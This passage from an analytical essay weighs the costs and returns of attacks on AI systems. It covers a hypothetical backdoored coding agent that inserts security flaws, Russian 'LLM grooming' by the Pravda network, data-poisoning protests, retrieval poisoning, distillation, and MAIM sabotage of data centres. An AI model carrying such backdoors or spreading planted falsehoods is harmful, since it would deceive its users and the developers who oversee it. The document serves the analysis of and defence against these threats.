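| Amount of contaminated data | Measured for simple behaviours, up to 13 billion parameters | Measured for a few subjects on small models | Measured on small models, with material a filter could catch |
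| Chance of getting through to a commercial model | Guess, with a partial estimate for web comments | Guess, with the same partial estimate | Guess |
| Success of repairs | Measured up to 8 billion parameters, with mixed results | Measured for medical answers and company preferences | Inferred from ordinary training practice |
| Loss to the victim | Guess | Guess | Partly calculable from the price of training |
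| Attacker's staff and secrecy | Guess | Guess | Guess |

Banerjee and Aarne imagine Chinese operatives planting a backdoor in an American coding agent in 2028. The agent adds subtle security flaws when it detects American software, and nobody notices for nine months. Since the agent has written almost all new code in that time, companies can't tell which of their programs are safe and have to rewrite enormous amounts of software. If the rewriting cost $10 billion, a $1 million attack with a 0.1% chance of success would have a *k* of 10.

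That calculation is a stronger argument for backdoors than any based on retraining, but most of the loss falls on the laboratory's customers. A hostile government might count all of it as a gain. A rival company would benefit only to the extent that customers left the laboratory or made it pay compensation. The operatives in the story also begin by stealing engineers' credentials and working out how the laboratory's filters operate, so they would spend far more than the price of the text.

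Planted falsehoods are easier to find and fairly cheap to repair. Banerjee and Aarne consider even systematic political bias relatively easy to detect in standard evaluations, and the medical screen and clean instruction training described earlier worked quite well. A falsehood would probably have to cause a lawsuit, a serious accident or a wide loss of trust to justify a large *L*, and none of the experiments measured how likely that is.

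General degradation would be the most useful of the three to an economic competitor, but filler text at $1 per million tokens had a *k* of at most 0.37 in the earlier calculation. A developer that notices the model is learning badly after a tenth of the $9 million run can also go back to a checkpoint, losing at most $900,000 of computing. Banerjee and Aarne doubt that states would put substantial resources into this kind of sabotage until AI becomes more important to weapons development.

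## Contaminated data in actual use

Outside the laboratory, people have contaminated AI systems' data to spread propaganda, to protest, to advertise and to protect their own work. Nearly all the measured effects come from retrieval contamination rather than changes to a trained model. To show that planted text changed a trained model, an outsider would need a second model trained without that text, which companies don't supply.

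### The Pravda network

The Pravda network is a group of about 150 websites that republish Russian state media, pro-Kremlin commentators and official statements in dozens of languages. It started in April 2022. Viginum, a French agency that monitors foreign disinformation, traced it to TigerWeb, a web company in Russian-occupied Crimea. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the network published 3.6 million articles in 2024, or about 10,000 a day. According to Pulse-Z, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue put the 2024 rate at about 6,000 a day but later counted up to 23,000 a day.

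Hardly anybody reads these articles. One of the English-language sites averaged 955 visitors a month, compared with about 14.4 million for the Russian state broadcaster RT. The American Sunlight Project therefore suspected that the network was writing for machines, and called the tactic "LLM grooming". Leaked plans from a different operation, run by the sanctioned Social Design Agency, provide some direct evidence that Russian organisations want to influence AI. The plans, first reported by Bloomberg and summarised in Lautman's *Russia Is Trying to Groom AI Into Repeating Its Lies*, included more than 200,000 web pages aimed at Germany and monthly quotas for influencing AI systems.

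Nobody seems to have published the Pravda network's budget, but producing text can't be a large part of it. If the average article is 1,000 tokens long, a year's output is 3.6 billion tokens, which a language model could translate or rewrite for $3,600 at $1 per million tokens. Staff and servers presumably cost much more. That output would make up 0.024% of a 15-trillion-token corpus, well above the 0.001% that made a small model more likely to repeat false medical claims in the vaccine experiment. But the network copies its material and posts the same stories on many sites, so deduplication would probably remove much of it before training.

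The best-known measurement is NewsGuard's *A well-funded Moscow-based global ‘news’ network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools* (2025). NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources, asked ten chatbots about 15 false claims that the network had spread. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 answers, refuted it in 48.22% and gave no useful answer in the rest.

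At least some of the chatbots' answers must have come from web searches, although NewsGuard describes the chatbots as "infected", which suggests that the network had changed the models. In an audit that NewsGuard published on 6 March, four chatbots repeated a claim from February 2025 that Ukrainian soldiers had burned an effigy of Donald Trump. That left almost no time for anybody to train a model on the claim and release it.

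### Later audits

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, found much smaller effects. On 22 April 2025, researchers asked ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2 the same 13 questions, four times from Britain and four times from Switzerland. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site, but only four cited Pravda in support of a false claim.

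The two audits differ more on how often chatbots endorse the network's claims than on how often they cite it. NewsGuard found links to the network's false stories in 56 of 450 chatbot answers (12%). The later study reused five of NewsGuard's questions, and 14 of the 160 answers to them (9%) cited a Pravda site. Its researchers accuse NewsGuard of treating claims that a chatbot had flagged as disinformation as if the chatbot had simply repeated them. NewsGuard had a separate category for refutations, but it counted a false claim repeated with a warning as misinformation.

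Almost all of the 34 citations came from questions about obscure claims, such as stories about biological laboratories in Armenia. The researchers think data voids, subjects on which a search engine finds little reliable text, explain this better than deliberate manipulation does. I think both explanations could be true, since a propagandist can create a void by inventing an event that nobody else has reason to cover. The more useful finding for the cost comparison is that the network reaches chatbots mainly through questions few people ask.

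The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) reports commissioned tests of Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large on data voids, which here are subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream news hardly covers. Both models repeated the contested claim in about 70% of 128 answers. When they repeated it, Mistral presented it as true 48% of the time and Claude 28%. Asked eight times whether Russia had taken the Ukrainian village of Volnoye, Mistral gave answers that ranged from finding no evidence to saying yes. These are worst-case figures, because the researchers chose the subjects for their lack of coverage.

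A much larger study, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), analysed 18,263 answers that four AI search assistants gave to ordinary election questions during Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. Sources owned or influenced by hostile states were cited in 34.6% of Russian-language answers, 9.8% of English ones and 4.0% of Latvian ones. But the Pravda network accounted for only 1% of those citations. Most went to openly Russian state media and institutions, often on well-documented subjects, and the answers were generally factual. Exposure to these sources didn't rise before the election, so the researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources.

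That result makes it hard to attribute much of the Russian influence on chatbots to the network. It also weakens data voids as a general explanation, although they may still explain the citations of the Pravda sites. Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI* describes a smaller German test in which chatbots cited the network in two of 30 queries. By then, the network's German edition had published more than 800,000 articles in three years.

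The number of people affected is very uncertain. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give users in the European Union at least 500,000 Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month. The estimate multiplies survey figures on chatbot use by the popularity of Ukraine in Google searches, the number of answers per visit and the share of answers with Russian influence. If each of four such inputs were 50% too high, the result would be about five times the true figure. An answer can also count as Russian-influenced without being false or drawing on the Pravda network.

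### What the targets did about it

Blocking the sites takes little effort, but it may not change the answers. In GDI's test, excluding 191 sites reduced the number of answers that drew on search results from them from 30 of 34 to one. The number of answers agreeing with the false claim hardly differed (10 in one condition and 13 in the other), though the sample was too small to detect a modest effect. The same claims often appear on other sites. Tonneau, Dubey and colleagues (2026), in *SWARM*, used trained coders to label 2,183 search results in nine languages, and found that a blocklist missed most of the pages supporting Russian propaganda narratives because many were on mainstream sites.

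At least one developer has filtered its training data to reduce propaganda. Tilde, a Latvian language-technology company, trained a 30-billion-parameter model for 34 European languages and blocked known propaganda sites, including the Pravda network. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) report in *TildeOpen LLM* that the remaining Russian text contained a lot of propaganda. They used a program to sort this text into 200 topics and deleted the topics whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, which removed about 5% of the Russian documents.

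If the deleted documents were of average length, Tilde lost about 4 billion tokens, or 0.2% of the amount it trained on. The loss was small, but it must have included ordinary Russian writing about history and war. The Pravda network didn't cause all of it, because Bergmanis and colleagues were responding to Russian propaganda in general, and European law already required them to exclude some of the sites.

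### Poison Fountain

Poison Fountain, a protest aimed at trained models, began in January 2026. Its organisers ask website owners to add links that lead AI crawlers to faulty material, including code that looks correct but contains subtle errors. The Register's *AI insiders seek to poison the data that feeds them* cites an anonymous source at a major US technology company, and says the project was inspired by a paper from October 2025, presumably the 250-document study by Souly and colleagues. The Register takes the paper to mean that a few documents can degrade a model's quality, but the contaminated model that Souly's team tested for general ability lost almost none of it.

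The project's supporters want to supply a terabyte of faulty data a day by the end of 2026, according to AI Minor News Flash's *Feed the AI Some Poison!* (2026). That would be about 250 billion tokens a day, enough to match the size of DeepSeek V3's training corpus in two months. Writing it with a language model would cost $250,000 a day at $1 per million tokens. Volunteers would need a cheaper method, such as altering existing code automatically or serving the same text many times.

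Serving the same text many times makes it easy to remove. In a forum comment, algernon (2026) called the project "terribly ineffective", partly because it told website owners to store its responses, so every crawler could get the same page. The commenter uses the name of a developer with a rival anti-crawler program, but the objection is good.

No developer appears to have reported a fault that it traced to Poison Fountain. The terabyte is a target for output and does not show how much text would reach a training set. Developers can also run some of the code they collect, which should expose many errors, though probably not the subtlest ones. If the project did cause damage, the developer might not recognise the cause or might not want to publicise the damage.

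### An invented hot-dog champion

Advertisers have less ambitious aims, and a journalist has shown how easily they can achieve them. Thomas Germain of the BBC spent 20 minutes writing an article that ranked him first among technology journalists at eating hot dogs and cited a championship that doesn't exist. *Poisoning AI Training Data*, by the security writer Schneier, quotes Germain's account of chatbots repeating the claim less than 24 hours later. Google's Gemini, its AI Overviews and ChatGPT repeated it, but Claude did not, according to Newser's *I Fooled AI Into Thinking I'm a Hot Dog Eating Champ* (2026).

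This was almost certainly retrieval contamination, despite the title of Schneier's post, because developers don't retrain and release their models overnight. Germain had also chosen an ideal data void, a subject with little competing content. His article cost $20 in working time at $60 an hour, but the same $20 would probably achieve very little on a subject like car insurance, where many companies compete for attention.

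An industry called generative engine optimisation (GEO) has grown up around that competition. GEO firms adapt web pages so that AI systems are more likely to use them. Demos, a British think tank, warned about GEO in a study of chatbots and a sanctioned Russian outlet. According to Lasi.lv's *Pētījums*, a Demos researcher said that GEO firms were quickly developing skills that hostile actors could use, although the firms were not waging information war for states.

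Promoting one's own product is hard to separate from damaging a competitor's. If a chatbot recommends three products, a firm that gets onto the list pushes another off it. There is little good evidence of firms planting false claims about competitors in AI answers, and there are few reliable prices for doing so. The harm would fall mainly on the competitor, through lost sales. The chatbot's developer would suffer only if users noticed and trusted the chatbot less.

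### Attackers who get in one another's way

An attacker may have to beat other attackers as well as honest sources when a subject is worth manipulating. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, tested seven published methods of planting documents in a collection that a model searches. In each round, they chose a question and at least two attackers, gave each attacker a different wrong answer to promote, and checked which of those answers the model gave. They rotated the wrong answers so that no method benefited from an easier one.

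| Method | Success when alone | Success against competitors |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87% | 58% |
| PoisonedRAG, knowing how the search component works | 84% | 12% |
| PoisonedRAG, without that knowledge | 74% | 8% |
| AdvDecoding | 49% | 11% |
| CorpusPoison | 41% | 6% |
| ContentPoison | 36% | 1% |
| GARAG | 7% | 1% |

Some of the decline is unavoidable, because attackers who want different answers can't usually all succeed. But the order also changed. AdvDecoding consistently beat the second version of PoisonedRAG when the two competed directly, although it was 25 percentage points less successful alone. Chen and colleagues gave each method *i* a strength θ_i and estimated its chance of beating method *j* as

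*e*^θ_i / (*e*^θ_i + *e*^θ_j).

GASLITE had a strength of 1.69 and the better version of PoisonedRAG had a strength of 0.11, so GASLITE should win about 83% of their contests. The two had looked almost equally good in the usual test with a single attacker.

Competition among attackers matters most to those with a particular message. A company that wants a chatbot to recommend its product has to keep outdoing its competitors, and much of their spending may cancel out. An attacker who only wants a rival's system to be unreliable doesn't care which wrong answer it gives, and other people's attacks may help.

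### Owners who contaminate what others copy

Some people contaminate their own work because they expect others to take it without permission. In January 2024, Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and colleagues at the University of Chicago released Nightshade, a program for artists. It makes small changes to a picture that people hardly notice, but that cause an image generator trained on such pictures to connect a word in the caption with the wrong thing, such as "dog" with a cat. In their experiments, fewer than 100 altered pictures could spoil the response to one word in Stable Diffusion XL, a widely used image generator.

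The Chicago researchers say they want to make training on unlicensed pictures expensive enough that developers will pay artists, which is in effect a cost-imposing strategy. Other researchers have since built LightShed, a program that detects and removes Nightshade's changes, so the extra cost to a careful developer may be modest. It isn't clear that Nightshade has harmed any commercial model.

The benefit of decoy pages is easier to measure, because they can reduce the load on a website. Gergely Nagy, a software developer, found that AI crawlers were using nearly all of his server's bandwidth, so he wrote iocaine, a free program that traps them among pages of generated nonsense. Ars Technica's *AI haters build tarpits to trap and trick AI scrapers* reports his claim that it immediately eliminated about 94% of the bot traffic to his site. According to Alden's *Poisoning scraperbots with iocaine*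 (2026), the program is meant to make such crawlers uneconomic to run. A training filter should be able to remove the nonsense easily, but the drop in Nagy's traffic did not depend on any model training on it.

AI companies have a similar problem with distillation. In February 2026, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* accused three Chinese laboratories of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect over 16 million exchanges with Claude. It attributed more than 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI and 150,000 to DeepSeek. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed published its report. Distillation is also a normal way to make smaller models, and Fortune (2026) notes that the line between theft and standard practice is unclear.

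Copying on this scale needn't cost much. If each exchange produced 2,000 tokens and the copiers paid $15 per million tokens, 16 million exchanges would have cost them $480,000. Anthropic responded by using programs to detect suspicious patterns, tightening account checks and sharing evidence with other companies. It is also developing ways to make Claude's answers less useful for unauthorised training without making them worse for legitimate customers, but doesn't say whether these involve deliberate errors. Yash Savani and colleagues demonstrated one possible method in 2025. It changes a model's choice of words so that other models learn less from its written reasoning, but stronger protection also makes the original model less accurate.

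### Why the owner's costs are different

An owner who contaminates its own material doesn't have to pay to place it, because the copier collects it. The owner also knows which part is false and has less need to share that information than an attacker on the open web, because an artist has no model to protect and a laboratory can leave its decoy answers out of its own training data. If the false material turns up in a competitor's model, it may help to prove the copying.

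The copier, however, can stop copying, which limits its losses. Suppose a developer can license a collection of pictures for $100,000 or take them without paying. Taking them is cheaper as long as the cost of checking them plus the expected damage from any altered pictures it misses is below $100,000. Above that, it should buy the licence, so contamination it knows about can't cost it more than $100,000. The artists then receive the licence fee, even if no altered picture ever reaches a model. They aren't racing the developer, so the thresholds from the contest models don't apply to them.

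Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in China, so a laboratory there can't respond to contaminated data by buying a licence. Its loss is limited by the cost of doing the work itself or copying another model. It may also have little time to check the copied answers. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's alleged campaign, MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to the new model within 24 hours. But coding was one of MiniMax's main targets, and coding answers are easier to check than most because a copier can run the code.

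The owner has to deal with false alarms, which are the victim's problem in ordinary data filtering. Suppose a company has a million accounts, of which 24,000 belong to copiers, and its detector catches 90% of these but wrongly flags 1% of the others. It would flag 21,600 copiers and 9,760 legitimate customers. That is far better than the one correct flag in 444,000 in the earlier filtering example, but nearly a third of the accounts receiving deliberately worse answers would belong to legitimate customers. Copiers can also make the sorting harder. Anthropic found that one reseller controlled more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed the copying with unrelated customers' requests.

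## Attacks on data centres and training runs

An attacker who breaks into a laboratory's network, or fires a missile at its data centre, doesn't have to get false text past a filter. An intruder can interfere with training directly, which makes it much easier to lower the quality of the whole model. But intrusion needs skilled people and good intelligence, and an attack by force may start a war.

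Some strategists claim that attacking data centres and training runs is also easier than defending them. This claim is central to Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), a proposal for deterrence through threats of sabotage.

### The argument for MAIM

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that states have reason to sabotage a rival that is close to building superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks. The rival may be able to use it to dominate every other country, and if the rival loses control of it, everybody is in danger.

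States must be able to detect a rival's AI project before they can attack it. According to the paper, they would do this mainly through espionage, and at most companies a spy would need only one undisclosed flaw in a phone or a workplace chat program. The clearest danger sign would be an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research without people.

States must also be able to disable a rival's AI project. Hendrycks and colleagues describe an escalation ladder that runs from espionage through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. Contaminating training data is one form of covert sabotage. Training runs often disappoint for reasons other than sabotage, so a victim may not realise that anyone interfered. Hendrycks and colleagues expect that strikes would probably be unnecessary.

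Finally, a government that expects rivals to disable its project should decide not to race for superintelligence. But as with covert poisoning, sabotage can deter only if the victim notices it, so the attacker has to give up some of the protection of secrecy.

The argument depends on protection being impractical, since otherwise the developer would pay for it and carry on. Hendrycks and colleagues write that nobody can currently defend an above-ground data centre from hypersonic missiles. They estimate that building underground could take three to five times as long and bring total spending to several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in. They cite no source for these estimates and don't estimate what the attacks would cost.

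The cost looks less prohibitive than it did in 2025. A $300 billion project would equal about 40% of the combined capital spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect in 2026. The delay is a bigger problem, because a data centre that normally takes two years to build would take six to ten.

Since its aim is prevention, MAIM can work without a high cost-exchange ratio, but it requires an attack that succeeds at a cost the attacker can bear, against a developer who can't buy adequate protection in time. Even a very cheap attack won't deter a developer who can easily absorb the damage.

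### Objections and replies

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments can't see one another's progress well enough. They can count chips and data centres, but a new algorithm may matter more. DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a strong model that needed comparatively little hardware. Research is also spread over many laboratories and may advance faster than intelligence agencies can report. Arnold worries that the United States might take chips meant for a Chinese cloud service as evidence of a race to superintelligence and attack without cause, or miss a real breakthrough.

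Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, whether or not states adopt MAIM. They also say that, in most projections, recursive self-improvement would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond. Their first point is fair, and inspections of the kind they propose could reduce mistakes. But it doesn't show that a government could identify the right target today, and the work of identifying it should be counted as part of the effort an attack requires.

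Others doubt that an attack would stop a determined developer. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a country can rebuild a data centre, move the training elsewhere, or spread it over several sites. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the largest data centres are too big and produce too much heat to hide underground easily, and that securing everything would take time and effort away from the race. They add that the threat of sabotage alone can make a rival spend heavily on protection, leaving less for research.

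That is a cost-imposing strategy in the strict sense. In the earlier formula for *k*, the whole return could come from the extra defence spending, *D*, even if the chance of a successful attack, *q*, were zero. Laboratories would have spent some of that money without the threat, because they also need to keep thieves out. The original paper also recommends formal understandings not to fortify data centres, partly because even rumours of fortification could cause alarm. A government can't rely on its rival to waste money on fortification while also asking it not to fortify.

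Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND make a related objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. If a country gives up its project, it loses the project, and if it goes ahead and suffers an attack, it loses much the same thing. It may as well try. Suppose success is worth *V*, the project costs *C*, and sabotage stops it with probability *s*. The country should go ahead if

(1 − *s*)*V* > *C*.

With *V* at $1 trillion and *C* at $50 billion, sabotage has to succeed more than 95% of the time for the project to have a negative expected return. If the attacker also did $1 trillion of damage to other things the country values whenever it stopped the project, a success rate of about 48% would be enough. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why the ladder may extend to "broader hostilities", since losing the project is a weak deterrent when the prize is so large.

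Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can help without stopping development. If rivals threaten the riskiest methods most strongly, a developer has a reason to choose safer ones, and if it fortifies itself instead, it reveals its intentions. This claim is more defensible than the original but narrower, because a developer who switches to a safer method is still competing.

Wildeford and Delaney also think MAIM lacks a clear red line. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but a developer can approach superintelligence in many small steps, none of which seems worth a war. Hendrycks and Khoja propose the intelligence recursion as one red line and argue that precise lines aren't essential. For example, American generals have suggested that the United States might answer a sufficiently destructive cyberattack with nuclear weapons. They haven't said how destructive it would have to be, yet nobody has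 taken down the American power grid.

Wildeford and Delaney use almost the same fact against MAIM. They argue that China might not dare to sabotage an American AI project, because the 2018 American nuclear policy review raised the possibility of a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. If a vague threat protects the power grid, it may protect data centres too. Hendrycks and Khoja respond that norms will change once governments regard a bid for superintelligence as close to an act of war. That could happen, but until it does, their own example favours the defender.

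In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, Delaney assigns rough probabilities to the steps of the argument: a 70% chance that China would expect an American superintelligence to leave it nearly powerless, a 60% chance that it would then delay American AI by at least six months through attacks, and a 60% chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. Multiplying these gives about 25%. He treats the three as largely independent, although he says China is less likely to attack if it expects the United States to escalate. The result is one informed person's guess, but it shows that an argument with fairly plausible steps can have an unlikely conclusion.

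### The price of keeping intruders out

A model's weights are its learned parameters, and whoever copies them has the model. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo, Karpur and colleagues, identifies 38 distinct ways to steal them and sorts possible attackers into five levels, which provide a scale for the attacker's costs.

| Type of operation | People and time | Budget for the operation |
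|---|---|---|
| Amateur | One person, several days | Up to $1,000 |
| Opportunistic professional | One person, several weeks | Up to $10,000 |
| Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months | Up to $1 million |
| Standard operation by a leading state agency | 100 people, one year | Up to $10 million |
| Top-priority operation by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years | Up to $1 billion |

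The budgets cover only the operation itself, not the infrastructure and access that a state agency may have spent decades building. Leaving these out is correct when the agency is deciding on one more operation, because it has already paid for them, but the full cost of the capability is much higher.

The scale is for theft, and sabotage may be harder or easier in a particular case, but the scale can be roughly combined with the simple contest model, in which China needs a *k* of 5 to 6.7. A Chinese operation costing $10 million would have to destroy $50–67 million of American work. If it could spoil a whole training run the size of Grok 4's, which cost about $490 million, it would need a 10–14% chance of success. A $1 billion operation would have to destroy at least $5 billion of work, or about ten such runs. Few competitors would spend that much just to catch up, though a government might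 to prevent a superintelligence.

RAND matches the five kinds of attacker with five levels of security. In 2024 it judged that the highest level was out of reach and that a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to achieve it. There seems to be no published estimate of its cost. Lost productivity may be a larger expense than equipment. If a laboratory spends $20 billion a year and strict security makes its work 5% less productive, it loses $1 billion a year, as much as the budget of the most expensive operation in the table.

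RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* extends the framework to the methods behind a model and identifies 44 ways of obtaining them. These methods are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and someone can reveal one in a brief conversation. This spread also makes sabotage easier to recover from, because a laboratory that loses a training run or a building still has most of the knowledge it needs to start again.

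### What Stuxnet cost

The best evidence on both sides' costs comes from Stuxnet, a malicious program that the United States and Israel used to damage centrifuges that enriched uranium at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010. Scholars disagree about whether it shows that cyberattacks are easy or hard.

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University estimated its costs. Slayton (2017), in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?*, argues that costs alone are the wrong measure, because each side also cares about what it stands to gain or lose. Her policy brief, *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017), compares the attacker's benefit minus its cost with the defender's benefit minus its cost:

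(*B*_a − *C*_a) against (*B*_d − *C*_d).

She found that skilled labour dominated both sides' costs. The attackers needed people who could find and exploit unknown software flaws, and nuclear engineers who understood how to disrupt enrichment. Iran needed people to manage and defend its computers. She judged the stakes by how much revenue the United States had been willing to give up to undermine the nuclear programme, and how much Iran had been willing to give up to maintain it.

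Slayton concluded that the attack probably cost hundreds of millions of dollars and the defence tens of millions. Both sides seemed to value the programme at around $10 billion a year. If the attack cost $300 million and the defence $30 million, the attacker spent ten times as much as the defender, but both sums are small compared with $10 billion. She therefore doubts that leaders on either side paid much attention to the costs.

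Slayton's estimate is much higher than the programmers' pay. Ten programmers earning $88,000 a year for four years would cost about $3.5 million, and counting only that would make the attack look far cheaper than the defence. The main expense was intelligence, because the attackers had to know how the Iranians controlled the pressure in their centrifuges, and engineers often pass on such details without writing them down. *More on Stuxnet* (Schneier, 2013) quotes an estimate that hiding the attack took more than half of the development cost. A Dutch newspaper later put the total at $1 billion, according to Dark Reading's *US, Israel Used Dutch Spy to Launch Stuxnet Malware Against Iran* (2024). That is higher than Slayton's figure, but it supports her view that the attack was expensive.

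Slayton calls Stuxnet relatively ineffective because it set Iran back by less than three months. The attack's return depends on how one values that delay. If Iran only had to replace 1,000 centrifuges at $20,000 each, it lost $20 million, and a $300 million attack had a *k* of about 0.07. If three months' delay cost Iran a quarter of the programme's annual value, it lost $2.5 billion, and *k* was about 8. The second figure is probably too high, since a delayed programme keeps most of its value, but the delay may still have cost Iran far more than the equipment. Neither figure includes two further effects that Slayton attributes to the attack: she thinks it strengthened Iran's resolve and led it to develop its own cyber operations.

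Valeriano (2017), in *Offending and Defending in Cyberspace*, objects that Stuxnet is probably an outlier because it was an enormous operation against an isolated plant with rather cheap security measures. Slayton answers in her *Author's Response to Article Review 83* (2017) that an unusual case can be worth studying if others may try to imitate it. She accepts that her figures are accurate only to within an order of magnitude.

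They also disagree about whether anyone could calculate an attack's chance of success. Valeriano suggests using wargames. Slayton had asked an organiser of the US National Security Agency's defence exercise how many attempts a successful intrusion took, and learned that nobody counted because counting would have distracted the participants. The organiser also thought the exercise was too artificial to provide good data. Attackers seldom reveal their failures, so the price of a known success leaves out the failed attempts.

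Slayton attributes Stuxnet's high cost mainly to the difficulty of producing a precise physical effect, which is harder than breaking into a network. The difficulty of attacking a training run falls between the two. An intruder who openly deletes files needs little knowledge of AI, but the laboratory may have copies. Making a model slightly worse without anyone noticing is more like Stuxnet, since the attacker has to understand the training process and the checks on it. But laboratories keep much of that knowledge on computers, where a spy can read it, so such an attack would probably cost less than Stuxnet did, though nobody has published an estimate.

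### How AI changes the price

AI may lower the cost of the skilled labour that made Stuxnet so expensive, but it can also lower defenders' labour costs. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) reports that scholars tend to think cyberspace favours attackers, though there is no consensus. It examines which way AI is likely to push the balance rather than which side is ahead.

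In one simulation, the UK AI Security Institute tests how much of a 32-step attack on a company network AI models can complete. The attack would take a human expert roughly two days. Given 10 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-4o (August 2024) completed 1.7 steps on average, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) completed 9.8. In April 2026 the institute reported that Claude Mythos Preview, a newer Anthropic model, had completed the whole attack in three of ten attempts, with up to 100 million tokens per attempt.

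At $1 per million tokens, an attempt of that length costs $100, or about $330 per success. At $30 per million, it costs $3,000, or $10,000 per success, which is more than many specialists would charge for two days. So the model isn't necessarily cheaper than a person, but an attacker can run a thousand copies without recruiting a thousand specialists. A real laboratory would have defenders watching its network, though, and the simulated network had none.

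Defenders have also made progress. In the August 2025 final of a competition run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, automated systems found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software and repaired 43 of them, at an average cost of about $152 per task. But repairing software in a competition is easier than getting everyone to install the repair. When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, it said the model had found thousands of serious flaws and that more than 99% of them remained unpatched. AI could now find flaws cheaply, and faster than maintainers could check and fix them.

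Slayton describes this contest as a race in which both sides search for flaws and the defender tries to fix each one before the attacker can use it. Suppose a system has *N* flaws, the defender fixes each with probability *p*, and the attacker finds each with probability *a*. If these events are independent, the attacker's chance of having at least one usable flaw is

1 − (1 − *a*(1 − *p*))^*N*.

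| | Attacker finds | Defender fixes | Chance of a usable flaw among 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 10% | 90% | 63% |
| AI helps both, but repairs lag | 50% | 95% | 92% |
| AI helps both, and repairs keep up | 50% | 99% | 39% |

These percentages are invented, but they illustrate how the same improvement in the attacker's tools can leave the defender worse or better off, depending on how quickly the defender makes repairs. The defender also has an advantage if both sides use similar models, because they will tend to find the same flaws. A laboratory that builds one of the strongest models can use it to search its own systems for flaws before anyone else has access to the model. Slayton thinks most failures of cyberdefence have been failures of management, and a laboratory that leaves known flaws unrepaired would waste this advantage.

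Better software can't protect a laboratory from a missile or an engineer recruited by a rival. If AI makes laboratories much harder to hack, a government determined to stop a rival's project may have to consider more violent methods. Delaney therefore suggests that people who favour MAIM should not want laboratories to reach the highest level of cybersecurity, since a successful cyberattack might make a strike unnecessary. Weaker cybersecurity would also make it easier to steal from laboratories.

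## What the cost comparison leaves out

A strategist who knows an attack's exact cost-exchange ratio can still make a bad decision, because the ratio only compares one attacker's spending with one rival's loss, in dollars. It leaves out how much the loss matters to the rival, how the rival responds, and who else is harmed. Most of these omissions make contamination look like a better investment than it is, though some of the omitted factors favour the attacker.

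### What the rival stands to lose

A victim can be right to spend far more than its attacker. Suppose an attack costs $100,000 and has a 1% chance of ruining a model that would have earned $20 billion. The expected loss is $200 million, so the laboratory should be willing to pay $50 million for a screening system that reliably stops the attack. Then *k* is 500, but the laboratory is $150 million better off than it would be without the system and has no reason to give up the project.

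The loss may also be trivial to the company that bears it. Amazon's planned capital spending for 2026 is about $25 million an hour, so a $50 million loss equals about two hours of it. A small developer that lost the same amount might have to close.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that analysts can use dollars, capabilities such as armoured divisions, or utility (how much the expense hurts) to measure what each side puts into a conflict. They think utility is often the most relevant measure for strategy and the hardest to obtain. Dollars are easier to count, but using them requires an assumption about what a dollar is worth to each side. If a dollar is worth less to the richer side, *k* overstates what a poor attacker achieves against a rich rival and understates what a rich attacker achieves against a poor one.

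Governments will also bear heavy losses for something they care about. In *Assumption #2*, a paper for the Washington think tank the Atlantic Council, Borghard (2021) argues that the country under pressure almost always has more at stake than the one applying it. She gives the example of Bashar al-Assad, who cared more about the outcome of Syria's civil war than the United States did. Her cases involve military threats, but a government that believes its security depends on AI would presumably also tolerate a lot of waste.

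An advocate of contamination can reply that attacks should target engineers' time rather than money, because engineers who understand a laboratory's data are scarce and even a rich company can't quickly replace them. This is a good argument for attacks that do take up those engineers' time, but not for attacks that mainly make filtering more expensive.

### Defences that outlast the attack

A rival that discovers contamination can license books and archives, check documents against trusted copies, or generate more of its own training text. These measures are expensive, but the rival can use the results for many later models.

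The attacker's return therefore falls with each attack, as in the earlier example of a new screening system. If a laboratory spends $10 million on a checked collection of documents that defeats a $1 million attack on each of five models, *k* is 10 after the first attack and 2 after all five.

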